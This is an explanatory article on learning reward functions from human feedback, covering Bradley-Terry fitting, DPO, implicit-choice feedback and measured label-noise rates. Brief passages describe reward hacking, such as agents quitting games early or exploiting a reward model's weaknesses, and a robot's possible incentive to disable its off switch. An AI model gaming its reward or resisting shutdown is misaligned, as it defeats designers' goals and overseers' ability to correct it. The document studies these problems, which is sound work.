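# Learning rewards from noisy, partial and non-comparative human feedback

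## What does standard preference learning assume about the people it learns from?

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their judgements of an AI system's behaviour. In the standard version, a person (the labeller) looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. From many such comparisons, an algorithm estimates a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number, with higher numbers for behaviour people want more. A second algorithm then trains the AI system to score well on that estimate. When this training uses reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a reward, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

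Most language model providers still rely heavily on RLHF to align their models with human preferences, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), though they disclose little about how they do it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, as now the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents.

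Choices are not numbers, and turning one into the other takes a model of how people choose. The usual model is very simple.

### Why learn a reward at all?

A designer could instead write the reward function by hand. This works for a game with a score but is much harder for a household robot, an example that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses to motivate the method. A reward given only for final success provides too little information to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards for steps that usually lead to success. The learner may then collect the small rewards and never finish the task. The survey also cites agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Behaviour that scores highly on the written reward but defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

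With language models, the designer can hardly even draft a reward function, because nobody can write down precisely what makes a response good. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy for that missing definition.

People can also show the system what to do, but only if they can do it themselves. Few people can demonstrate a good gait for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method designed for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but may not be able to perform it.

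### The pipeline

InstructGPT is the template for preference learning in language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it at OpenAI from GPT-3, an earlier model, and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and trained the model in three steps.

1. The labellers wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
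2. For some 33,000 prompts, the labellers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The team cut each ranking into all its pairs (six pairs for four responses, 36 for nine) and fitted a reward model to them. A reward model is a learned estimate of the reward function, here a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number.
3. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

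The third step carries a brake. Leaving aside some extras, the quantity to maximise is

average reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The KL weight λ sets the price of moving. The brake is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Without it, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in their survey for statisticians, the language model can drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

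Everything that people contribute to steps 2 and 3 passes through the fitted reward model, so the fit deserves a closer look.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Call the two behaviours A and B. Each is a trajectory, which means a sequence of states and actions or, for a language model, a response to a prompt. The standard link between their rewards and the labeller's choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

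P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The rationality coefficient β controls how strongly choices depend on reward. At β = 0 the labeller picks either option with equal probability, and as β goes to infinity the probability of picking the option with the higher reward approaches 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

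Suppose β = 1 and A's reward is higher than B's by 1. Then the model predicts that labellers pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

Fitting works backwards from the recorded choices to the rewards, using maximum likelihood to find the rewards that make those choices most probable. If 73 of 100 labellers chose A, the likelihood is highest when the predicted probability of A is 0.73, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(73/27), or about 0.99. This is close to the true gap of 1, but the standard error with 100 answers is about 0.23, so any true gap between roughly 0.55 and 1.45 would be unsurprising. A real reward model uses a neural network instead of a single unknown gap and learns from thousands of prompts instead of one pair, but training minimises the same quantity, the sum of −log P over the recorded choices.

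The 73% is how often a labeller's choice agrees with the reward. Two such labellers choosing independently would agree with each other only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

The model also predicts preferences between pairs that nobody has compared. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's must be 2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that 88% of labellers will prefer A to C. This lets a reward model score a response it has never seen against others. But if most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, no reward function fits their preferences, whatever the value of β.

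### What comparisons leave open

A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it. The reward of a single response is not identifiable from comparisons, because the formula contains only the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding 10 to both rewards changes none of the predicted probabilities. In language-model training, labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so the added number could even differ from prompt to prompt. If one response scores 5 and a response to another prompt scores 3, the comparisons therefore give no evidence that the first is better. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the rewards so that the responses written by labellers averaged 0.

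The scale is open too. β and the reward gap enter the formula only as a product, so these three stories fit the 73% equally well:

| Rationality coefficient β | Reward gap | Predicted choice of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% |

The top row describes careless labellers who strongly prefer one option, and the bottom row describes careful labellers who slightly prefer it. More comparisons, of this pair or any others, cannot distinguish the two cases. Developers usually set β to 1, which makes its true value part of the reward's scale. This does little harm when labellers are identical, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the trained model as halving λ, which developers tune anyway. It becomes a problem when β differs between labellers.

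*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited comparisons would reveal about the reward if the true β were known. If labellers compare trajectory fragments of every length, including the empty fragment, which fixes the zero point, their answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. Comparing only whole trajectories from the start leaves some ambiguity in how the reward is distributed across steps.

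A labeller's mistakes can help show how much better one option is than another. A labeller who never errs picks the better option every time, whether the reward gap is 0.01 or 10, so their choices reveal only the order. If a labeller errs more often on close calls, the error rate also reveals the size of the gap. That size matters when a choice involves chance. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A coin toss between the worst and the best is worth 5 on average, which is better than getting the middle outcome for certain. If the rewards are instead 0, 1 and 1.1, the toss is worth 0.55 on average, and the middle outcome is better. The order of the outcomes is the same in both cases, so a system could not learn which to choose from error-free comparisons of the outcomes.

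Skalse and colleagues add that this depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise, a caveat that seems to me at least as important as the theorem. Suppose 46% of labellers pay attention and always pick the better response, A, while the other 54% answer at random. A then wins 46 + 27 = 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 1, as before, but the gap now depends only on how many labellers pay attention, not on how much better A is.

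### Training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes practical use of the freedom to shift rewards prompt by prompt. The model that best solves step 3 gives each response a probability equal to the starting model's probability times exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives λ × log(trained probability / starting probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is nearly impossible to compute, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore puts the log ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. (The DPO paper writes the KL weight as β, which is unrelated to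 the labeller's rationality.) This simplifies the computation, but as Liu and colleagues point out, DPO still assumes that one hidden reward produces the choices through the Bradley-Terry formula.

### The 2017 experiments

Much of this design goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who worked with simulated robots and Atari video games. Their labellers watched two clips of one to two seconds each and typically took three to five seconds to answer. They could choose from four answers: the left clip, the right clip, "tie" and "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. The researchers excluded "can't tell" answers from the data and asked labellers to use that option as little as possible.

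The researchers fitted the reward by Bradley-Terry, adding up the predicted reward over each clip, with one amendment. They assumed "a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random". A random answer is still right half the time, so this amounts to an error rate of 5% on even the clearest pairs, not 10%. With β set to 1 the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × logistic(gap) + 0.05

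which never rises above 95%. Their reason was that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer. The amendment also protects the fit. Under the plain formula, one slip of the finger on a pair with a gap of 10 adds 10 to the sum that the fit is trying to minimise, and a gap of 20 adds 20, so a few slips can drag the whole reward function towards them. With the amendment a single answer can never add more than about 3.

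With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using about 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. On most of the robotics tasks, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as answers computed from the true reward. They were more useful on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

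The Atari results were more mixed. Training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer computed answers. The researchers suggested labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling as possible causes. With human feedback, the system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

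### Six assumptions

The standard method depends on the following assumptions about the people who supply its data. Several of them already fit poorly in the two studies that did most to establish the method.

- The question is always a pair. The InstructGPT labellers in fact produced rankings, and the pairs cut from one ranking are not separate pieces of evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.
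- Every question gets a full answer. Dropping each "can't tell" is safe if people skip questions at random. They presumably skip the ones that are hard to judge.
- Labellers are interchangeable. Nothing in the formula records who answered. There is some support for this: reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on four groups of their labellers predicted the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups in the training data. But all of these people had passed the same screening test, and good prediction on average can hide a minority who want something else.
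- Errors depend only on the reward gap. Two short jokes and two long legal arguments with the same gap should, on this view, be equally easy to get right. The 10% amendment loosens the assumption slightly, though it gives every labeller and every pair the same chance of a random answer.
- The labeller sees all that matters. The usual rewards for the 2017 robotics tasks included a penalty for large torques, which are invisible in a video, and Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for that reason. That option exists only in a benchmark. Ouyang and colleagues faced a version of the problem that they could not remove, since their labellers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the users meant.
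- The form of feedback is fixed in advance. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores, which is a reasonable ground for a default. Kaufmann and colleagues list ten forms of feedback, among them corrections, numerical scores and plain language, and a labeller who has only two buttons cannot use any of these to explain that both responses are wrong.

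## How can different kinds of feedback be read as evidence about one reward?

People react to machines in many ways besides comparing two of their outputs. They push a robot's arm aside, tell it what to do, show it how, or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed learning from all of these reactions in the same way, by treating each as a choice from a set of options in which the person is more likely to pick an option with a higher reward. A comparison is the special case with two options, both shown to the person.

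### The formula

To apply this method to a kind of feedback, a developer has to specify a choice set and a grounding. The choice set is the list of options open to the labeller, even if nobody showed them the list. The grounding maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. This is necessary because a reward function assigns numbers to trajectories, not to sentences or button presses.

With choice set C and grounding ψ, the probability that the labeller picks option c is

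P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. An option that could stand for several trajectories counts with its average reward. If C holds just two trajectories, the formula turns into the Bradley-Terry model, with β in its usual role.

Learning then follows Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability which that candidate gave to the labeller's actual choice:

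P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The exact calculation is often infeasible, so developers approximate it or fall back on maximum likelihood, as in ordinary reward-model training.

### Switching the robot off

Pressing a robot's off button doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, so it seems to convey little about the reward. Jeon and colleagues note that earlier work had not spelled out how to learn a reward from it. In their version, the labeller can press the button or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the robot's trajectory up to that moment followed by standing still until time runs out, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was going to complete.

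Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and assigns equal probability to two reward functions, one under which crossing is allowed and one under which it is forbidden. Let β = 1.

| | Rug allowed | Rug forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Reward for halting | −1 | −1 |
| Reward for continuing | 0 | −2 |
| Chance that the labeller presses "off" | 27% | 73% |
| Probability after a press | 27% | 73% |

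The 73% in the fourth row is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)), and the 27% is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(0)). Since the two rewards started equally likely, the probability that the rug is forbidden becomes 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73%.

Halting is worth the same under both rewards, so all the evidence comes from the option the labeller turned down. Being stopped changes the robot's estimate of the reward, which will also affect how it treats the next rug. Silence is also evidence. If the labeller had let the robot carry on, the probability that the rug is allowed would have risen to 73%.

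How far one press moves the estimate depends on the starting probability and on β. If "forbidden" had started at 5%, a press would have raised it only to 12.5%. Starting from 50%, a press raises it to 52% if the labeller's β is 0.1, and to 99.3% if it is 5.

The case comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which examines whether a robot would have any incentive to disable its own off switch. If the human is rational, it has none, because they press the switch only when the planned action is bad for them. The robot in that game has only one action to take. Jeon and colleagues extended the idea to whole trajectories, but the two options in their model don't capture when the switch is pressed. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) model the timing directly. At every step, the probability of a stop depends on how far the robot's actions so far have fallen short of the best ones available,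 and recent shortfalls can count for more than old ones. A late stop is then also evidence that the labeller tolerated everything before it.

### Seven kinds of feedback in one table

The same two ingredients cover a surprising range of behaviour. This table follows Jeon and colleagues.

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each stands for itself |
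| Demonstration | Every trajectory the labeller could have shown | Each stands for itself |
| Correction by hand | Every push the labeller could have given | The robot's trajectory, smoothly bent to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press, or do nothing | Press: stand still from that moment. Nothing: carry on |
| Approval or disapproval | Approve, or disapprove | Approve: what the robot did. Disapprove: what the labeller had expected |
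| Language | Every instruction that makes sense in the setting | An equal chance of each trajectory that fits the words |
| State of the world | Every state the labeller could have left behind | An equal chance of each past that ends in that state |

Disapproval counts as a preference for the trajectory the labeller expected, because experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations, not on a fixed scale. However, the robot never sees the expected trajectory, so it has to guess it.

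Language shows most clearly why the options a person didn't choose matter. "Do not go into the water" permits a robot to stand still for ever, though people who say it don't usually mean that. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the labeller wants it to reach the far side of a pond or stay put. Under the first hypothesis, walking round is worth 2 and standing still is worth 0, and under the second these values are swapped. The instruction allows both trajectories, so its average reward is 1 under either hypothesis, and by itself it doesn't favour either one. But the labeller could also have said "Stay where you are", which is worth 0 under the first hypothesis and 2 under the second. With β = 1, a labeller who wants the robot on the far side chooses "Do not go into the water" 73% of the time, while one who wants it to stay put chooses it 27% of the time. The robot should therefore lean towards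 walking round. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula for language is equivalent to a standard model of it.

In the last row, the labeller need not have meant to communicate. For example, if a carpet lies across the shortest way to the door and has no footprints on it, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot should too. The original method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have produced the present state. To match the other rows, the version in the table averages the rewards of those pasts instead. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not equivalent. The average gives an absurd past as much weight as a sensible one, which seems a real drawback.

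Even a hand-written reward function can go in the table. Its choice set is the reward functions the designer might have written, and each stands for the behaviour it produces in the environments the designer used for testing. The robot can treat the function the designer wrote as strong evidence about the reward in those environments and weak evidence about the reward in others.

### Adding the evidence up

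Every row gives a probability that depends on the same unknown reward, so a robot can combine a demonstration on Monday with a press of the off button on Tuesday by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that the labeller's reactions are independent given the reward. The assumption fails when several kinds of feedback are available at once, because someone who switches the robot off has also decided not to correct it.

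Each kind of feedback gets its own β. With comparisons alone, an error in β only changes the scale of the learned reward. With two kinds of feedback, rescaling the reward can compensate for an error in only one β. The other determines how much weight a press gets relative to a comparison, and someone has to estimate or guess it.

In the limit of infinite β, each piece of feedback becomes a set of inequalities:

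r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C

If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of squares containing a rug and a goal. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal shows that the labeller dislikes the rug, but not how they value the goal. A demonstration is also preferred to all the paths that miss the goal, so it rules out more weights.

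They used this version in a case study with a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against keeping a suitable distance from a person and a table. The candidates were a grid of 1,371 weightings. The designer's own weights worked in two training layouts, but many of the weightings consistent with that behaviour failed in two other layouts. One improved trajectory and one comparison eliminated those, and every remaining candidate produced the right trajectory in all four layouts. This is a single case with error-free feedback, so it shows that the procedure for eliminating candidates works but gives little idea of how well it would work with real labellers.

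*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the inequalities to compare kinds of feedback. In a small simulated environment, five demonstrations left a smaller region of possible rewards than five comparisons, five corrections or five emergency stops, because each demonstration gives many inequalities and each of the others gives only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones, while an optimal demonstration shows only what is best. Emergency stops left the largest region in both cases.

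The inequalities have two weaknesses that the probabilities avoid. One mistaken press can permanently rule out the true reward, and a reward function that gives every trajectory the same number satisfies every inequality.

### Why an exponential?

Jeon and colleagues give a reason why the probability of a choice should grow exponentially with its reward. They derive the rule from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough.

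1. Let the labeller's average reward fall short of the best available by some amount ε. At ε = 0 the labeller is perfect. The largest possible ε is the gap between the best option and the worst.
2. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. Among them, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads the choices as evenly as the shortfall allows. The idea is to assume nothing about the labeller beyond ε.
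3. The solution to that problem is the exponential formula, with β set to whatever value produces the shortfall ε. A larger ε means a smaller β.

If two options are worth 0 and 1, the shortfall is the chance of picking the worse one. A labeller who picks it 27% of the time has β = 1, and one who picks it more than half the time has a negative β, as if they preferred bad outcomes.

The derivation shows which formula to use if the average shortfall is all one knows. People's mistakes may well have more structure, so Jeon and colleagues go too far in concluding that settling for good enough and following the exponential rule are equivalent. The derivation also makes β depend on the options being compared. If the same labeller, still willing to lose 0.27 on average, chooses between options worth 0 and 10, they can pick the worse one only 2.7% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.36.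 So if the average loss a person accepts stays constant, β changes with the options, although the usual practice is to treat it as constant.

In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the exponential differently, by requiring that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depend only on the gap between their values, regardless of the other options available. With three options, the ratio of A to C must equal the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C, while the corresponding gaps add. If better options must also be more probable, only an exponential turns sums into products in this way. With just two options, any rule that favours the better one more as the gap grows meets the requirement, so the argument gives no particular support for using the exponential in pairwise comparisons. Pitis also proposes the exponential rule as a standard for how an artificial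 agent should choose, not as a finding about people, and notes that the requirement fails when options are similar or redundant.

That failure matters for demonstrations, where most of the implied options are near-copies. Suppose a hundred slightly different routes pass to the left of a table and one passes to the right. If all are equally good, the formula with β = 1 predicts that a labeller will go right once in 101 times, so the robot treats a right-hand demonstration as strong evidence that the right is better. If it starts with even odds between "no difference" and "right is better by 3", the demonstration raises the probability of the second hypothesis to 94%. If the developer had counted the left-hand routes as one option, that probability would have risen only to 66%.

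### The options nobody saw

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in using implied choice sets. An implied set is valuable because the labeller does the searching. No interface could display every way of loading a dishwasher, but a person who demonstrates one has, roughly, rejected all the others. However, nobody observes the set, so the robot may get it wrong and learn a worse reward.

A labeller who has left the room cannot press the off switch. If the robot assumes that they can, it will count every uneventful crossing of the rug as approval, and ten crossings will move the odds that the rug is allowed from even to about 22,000 to one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such errors by how the assumed set of options differs from the real one.

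The formula is also difficult to use in practice. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, object that its sum may run over infinitely many trajectories, and that a single choice cannot express a ranking, a tie for best or a warning about what to avoid. They instead use partial orderings of recorded trajectories, in which a good demonstration ranks above the agent's own attempts and a failed one below them. This makes the sum manageable, but a demonstration no longer counts as evidence that it is better than trajectories nobody has tried. Baur and colleagues similarly object that the formalism does not itself provide a scalable method. They keep the single shared reward and fit a separate probability model for each kind of feedback.

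### Sorting feedback by how people give it

The formalism sorts feedback by what a robot can infer from it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also considers the person and the interface. It derives nine dimensions of feedback from a survey of 141 papers.

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, or none |
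| Expression | Explicit or implicit |
| Engagement | Unprompted or on request |
| Relation | One behaviour alone, or several against each other |
| Content | A particular behaviour, a feature of behaviour, or the labeller's own situation |
| Actuality | Observed or hypothetical |
| Time span | A step, a segment, an episode or the whole of the behaviour |
| Choice set size | Two, several or infinite |
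| Exclusivity | The only source of reward, or one of several |

The choice set is one of nine rows here, and the grounding corresponds to the "target" to which a piece of feedback applies. Much of the rest, such as engagement, has no counterpart in the formula. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up they could have ignored probably feels strongly, and someone who had every chance to object and did not may be agreeing. The formula can represent this only if the developer includes "say nothing" in the choice set.

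The basic formula also assumes that every option takes the labeller the same effort. A person who presses a button because writing an explanation would take ten minutes would therefore be interpreted as expressing a view about trajectories. Metz and colleagues include the ease of giving feedback among seven measures of its quality, and Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could add the labeller's effort to the model.

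How feedback should be read also depends on the labeller's intent. The formula describes a labeller who picks the option with the best outcome, which suits someone who just wants the robot to stop. A teacher might instead choose the most instructive option, such as an exaggerated detour around the rug. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish these literal and teaching motives. They also cite Milli and Dragan's finding that wrongly treating a teacher as literal can still produce a better estimate of the reward than treating them as a teacher.

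*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey preprint, divides feedback more simply into orderings, scores and words. It also records whether the feedback came from a person, a log of user behaviour, another model or an automatic test.

None of these classifications gives a probability, so a robot cannot use them to work out how far to change its estimate. They are better for identifying information that the formula would leave unused. In one example from Metz and colleagues, a person mentions that their eyesight is bad and that they may confuse small objects. The remark doesn't correspond to any trajectory, so it has no grounding. At most, the formula could approximate it with a lower β whenever the objects are small.

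## How noisy are human preference labels, and how much harm does the noise do?

Developers learn less from each comparison when labellers get more comparisons wrong. Published noise rates for preference data mostly lie between 20% and 40%, but they measure different things. Some are the rate at which two labellers disagree about the same comparison, and others are the rate at which a labeller disagrees with an expert. Labellers may also contradict their own earlier answers when asked the same question again, perhaps in different words.

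These rates can be far apart. Here are three imaginary groups of labellers, each choosing between the same two responses:

| Group | Disagree with each other | Disagree with an expert | Contradict themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone falls for the same fluent mistake | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% always want the short response, 40% the long one | 48% | 40% or 60%, depending on the expert's taste | 0% |
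| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The labellers in the top row would pass any check on agreement or consistency. Those in the middle row have made no mistakes, but they disagree almost as often as the labellers who toss coins.

### Disagreement with other labellers and with experts

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the truth, such as a domain expert's verdict. It cites a noise rate of 19–37% for human labels on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. That range probably measures disagreement between labellers instead. Pairs of human judges on MT-Bench agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when ties counted, so they disagreed exactly 19% and 37% of the time.

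The disagreement rate differs from the error rate because two people can disagree when only one of them is wrong. If each labeller errs independently with probability ε, two of them disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so 19% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 11%. The formula doesn't apply to the 37% figure, because a tie is a third possible answer there. It also assumes that every comparison has a right answer, which is false if labellers want different things.

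Experts are an unreliable standard too. Stiennon and colleagues, who collected the TL;DR dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, found that their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, but the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The 23% disagreement therefore can't be treated as the labellers' error rate.

Many published noise rates are measured without expert labels. Gao and colleagues list noise rates of 21–27% for reward models on TL;DR and 35–37% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data. These rates measure how often a model's choice differs from a human's, so a reward model that was always right would still have a "noise rate" equal to the humans' own error rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives an estimate of 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between chatbot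 responses. HH-RLHF contains no expert answers, so any such estimate depends on what the researchers use instead.

### The same person, asked again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether labellers agree with themselves, using two datasets of scores out of 100. People scored chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot in PluriHarms. The researchers used a measure of text similarity to find near-duplicate items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

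Both counts include cases that look reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same response as well as the same prompt, and scoring two different responses differently isn't a contradiction. The PluriHarms pairs came from seven pairs of requests. The researchers judged three of these to be equivalent, and in the other four they expected people to rate one request as more harmful. The 240 include about 106 pairs of scores from those four that differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction.

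The three equivalent pairs give a cleaner test:

| Difference between the two scores | Share of 281 pairs of scores |
|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 70.8% |
| 16–30 points | 12.5% |
| More than 30 points | 16.7% |

The gap between a labeller's two scores depended heavily on the topic. 5% of labellers gave scores more than 30 points apart to two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, while 24% did so for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, including one person who scored them 100 and 0.

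PRISM also contains 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 pairs to non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in opinion surveys in 1964. Ghafouri's team classed another 14 pairs as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of the remaining five pairs, four looked like careless reading and one like a real but unsettled view.

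This sorting is the researchers' own interpretation. They also looked only at pairs that were already inconsistent, so the 44 cases don't give a rate.

They also report that the median PRISM labeller was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. The median fits much better with a larger pool in their appendix, where 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. That pool probably includes different responses to the same prompt, since PRISM has people score several responses side by side.

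None of these rates can serve as a flip rate, the probability that a recorded comparison is the reverse of the intended one. Someone who scores a response 80 one day and 60 the next may still prefer it to a bad response on both days. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts some inconsistency, especially when two options are close in reward. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this explanation for weak preferences, but object that the model treats people who have no preference, and people whose answers depend on the wording of the question, in the same way.

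Better screening may not help much. In the study, the inconsistencies persisted among labellers who passed attention checks, and demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation between people.

### Simulated mistakes

With real labellers, nobody knows the true reward, so it is hard to find out which mistakes do the most damage. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead simulated labellers on four simulated robotics tasks with known rewards, two about walking and two about manipulating objects. One labeller was perfect, for reference, and each of the others had one weakness.

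| Labeller | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so errs mainly on close pairs | β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Finds the better clip, then reverses the answer at random, however large the gap | ε = 10% |
| Myopic | Judges mostly by the end of the clip | Each step counts 10% less than the one after it |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips are bad | Both earn less than a tenth of the agent's current average |
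| Equal | Calls two clips equal when they are close | The gap is less than a tenth of the agent's current average |

The myopic setting is quite severe. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method. PEBBLE reuses all of the agent's past experience and re-scores it whenever the reward model changes. They measured each algorithm's performance as a share of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and equal labellers, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. The researchers drew no conclusion about the myopic labeller.

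On a hard task with a four-legged robot, the skipping and equal labellers were more useful than the perfect one. One likely reason the equal labeller did better is that an answer of "about the same" shows that the gap between two options is small, whereas error-free choices show only their order.

The researchers also tried to limit the harm from wrong answers by training the reward model to give each recorded answer a probability of 95% instead of 100%. This helped only marginally in a test with the mistaken labeller on a walking task.

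*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded at least 99% of the time. Agents that learned from comparisons succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the answers were reversed, and 2.3% when 15% were reversed. With a stochastic labeller the success rate was 72%, but that test used a different algorithm and a shorter training run, so it doesn't show that stochastic errors do less harm than reversed answers.

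The same experiment suggests that noise does less damage when the agent has another source of reward. When Cao and colleagues added the learned reward to a rough hand-written one, based on the distances from hand to object and from object to goal, the success rate rose to 99% with 10% of the answers reversed and to 46% with 15% reversed.

### Noise in language-model training

Gao and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on language models, for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and for helpful dialogue (a part of HH-RLHF).

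1. They trained a large reward model, with 11 billion parameters, on the human comparisons and declared its scores to be the truth. This is the "gold" reward model.
2. A smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs.
3. The gold reward model picked the better response in each pair, and the researchers added errors to its answers at rates from 5% to 50%.
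4. They trained the smaller model on the result with DPO. They then asked how often the gold reward model scored its new responses above those of the model it had started from. This is the win rate.

Each experiment used one of three kinds of noise. Random noise reverses every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise draws labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, with β lowered until the desired share of labels is wrong. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before the scores are compared, to imitate a reward model that has only roughly learned what people want.

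To make 20% of the answers wrong, the researchers had to set β to about 1.1 for summaries and 1.9 for dialogues. At a β of 1, the error rate would be a little over 20% for summaries but nearly 30% for dialogues, because the dialogue responses were closer together on their reward scale. So the noise rate depends on which pairs people compare as well as on how careful they are.

The win rate fell as noise rose, slowly at first and then steeply. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%. With completely random labels, the win rate fell below 50%, so training had made the model worse.

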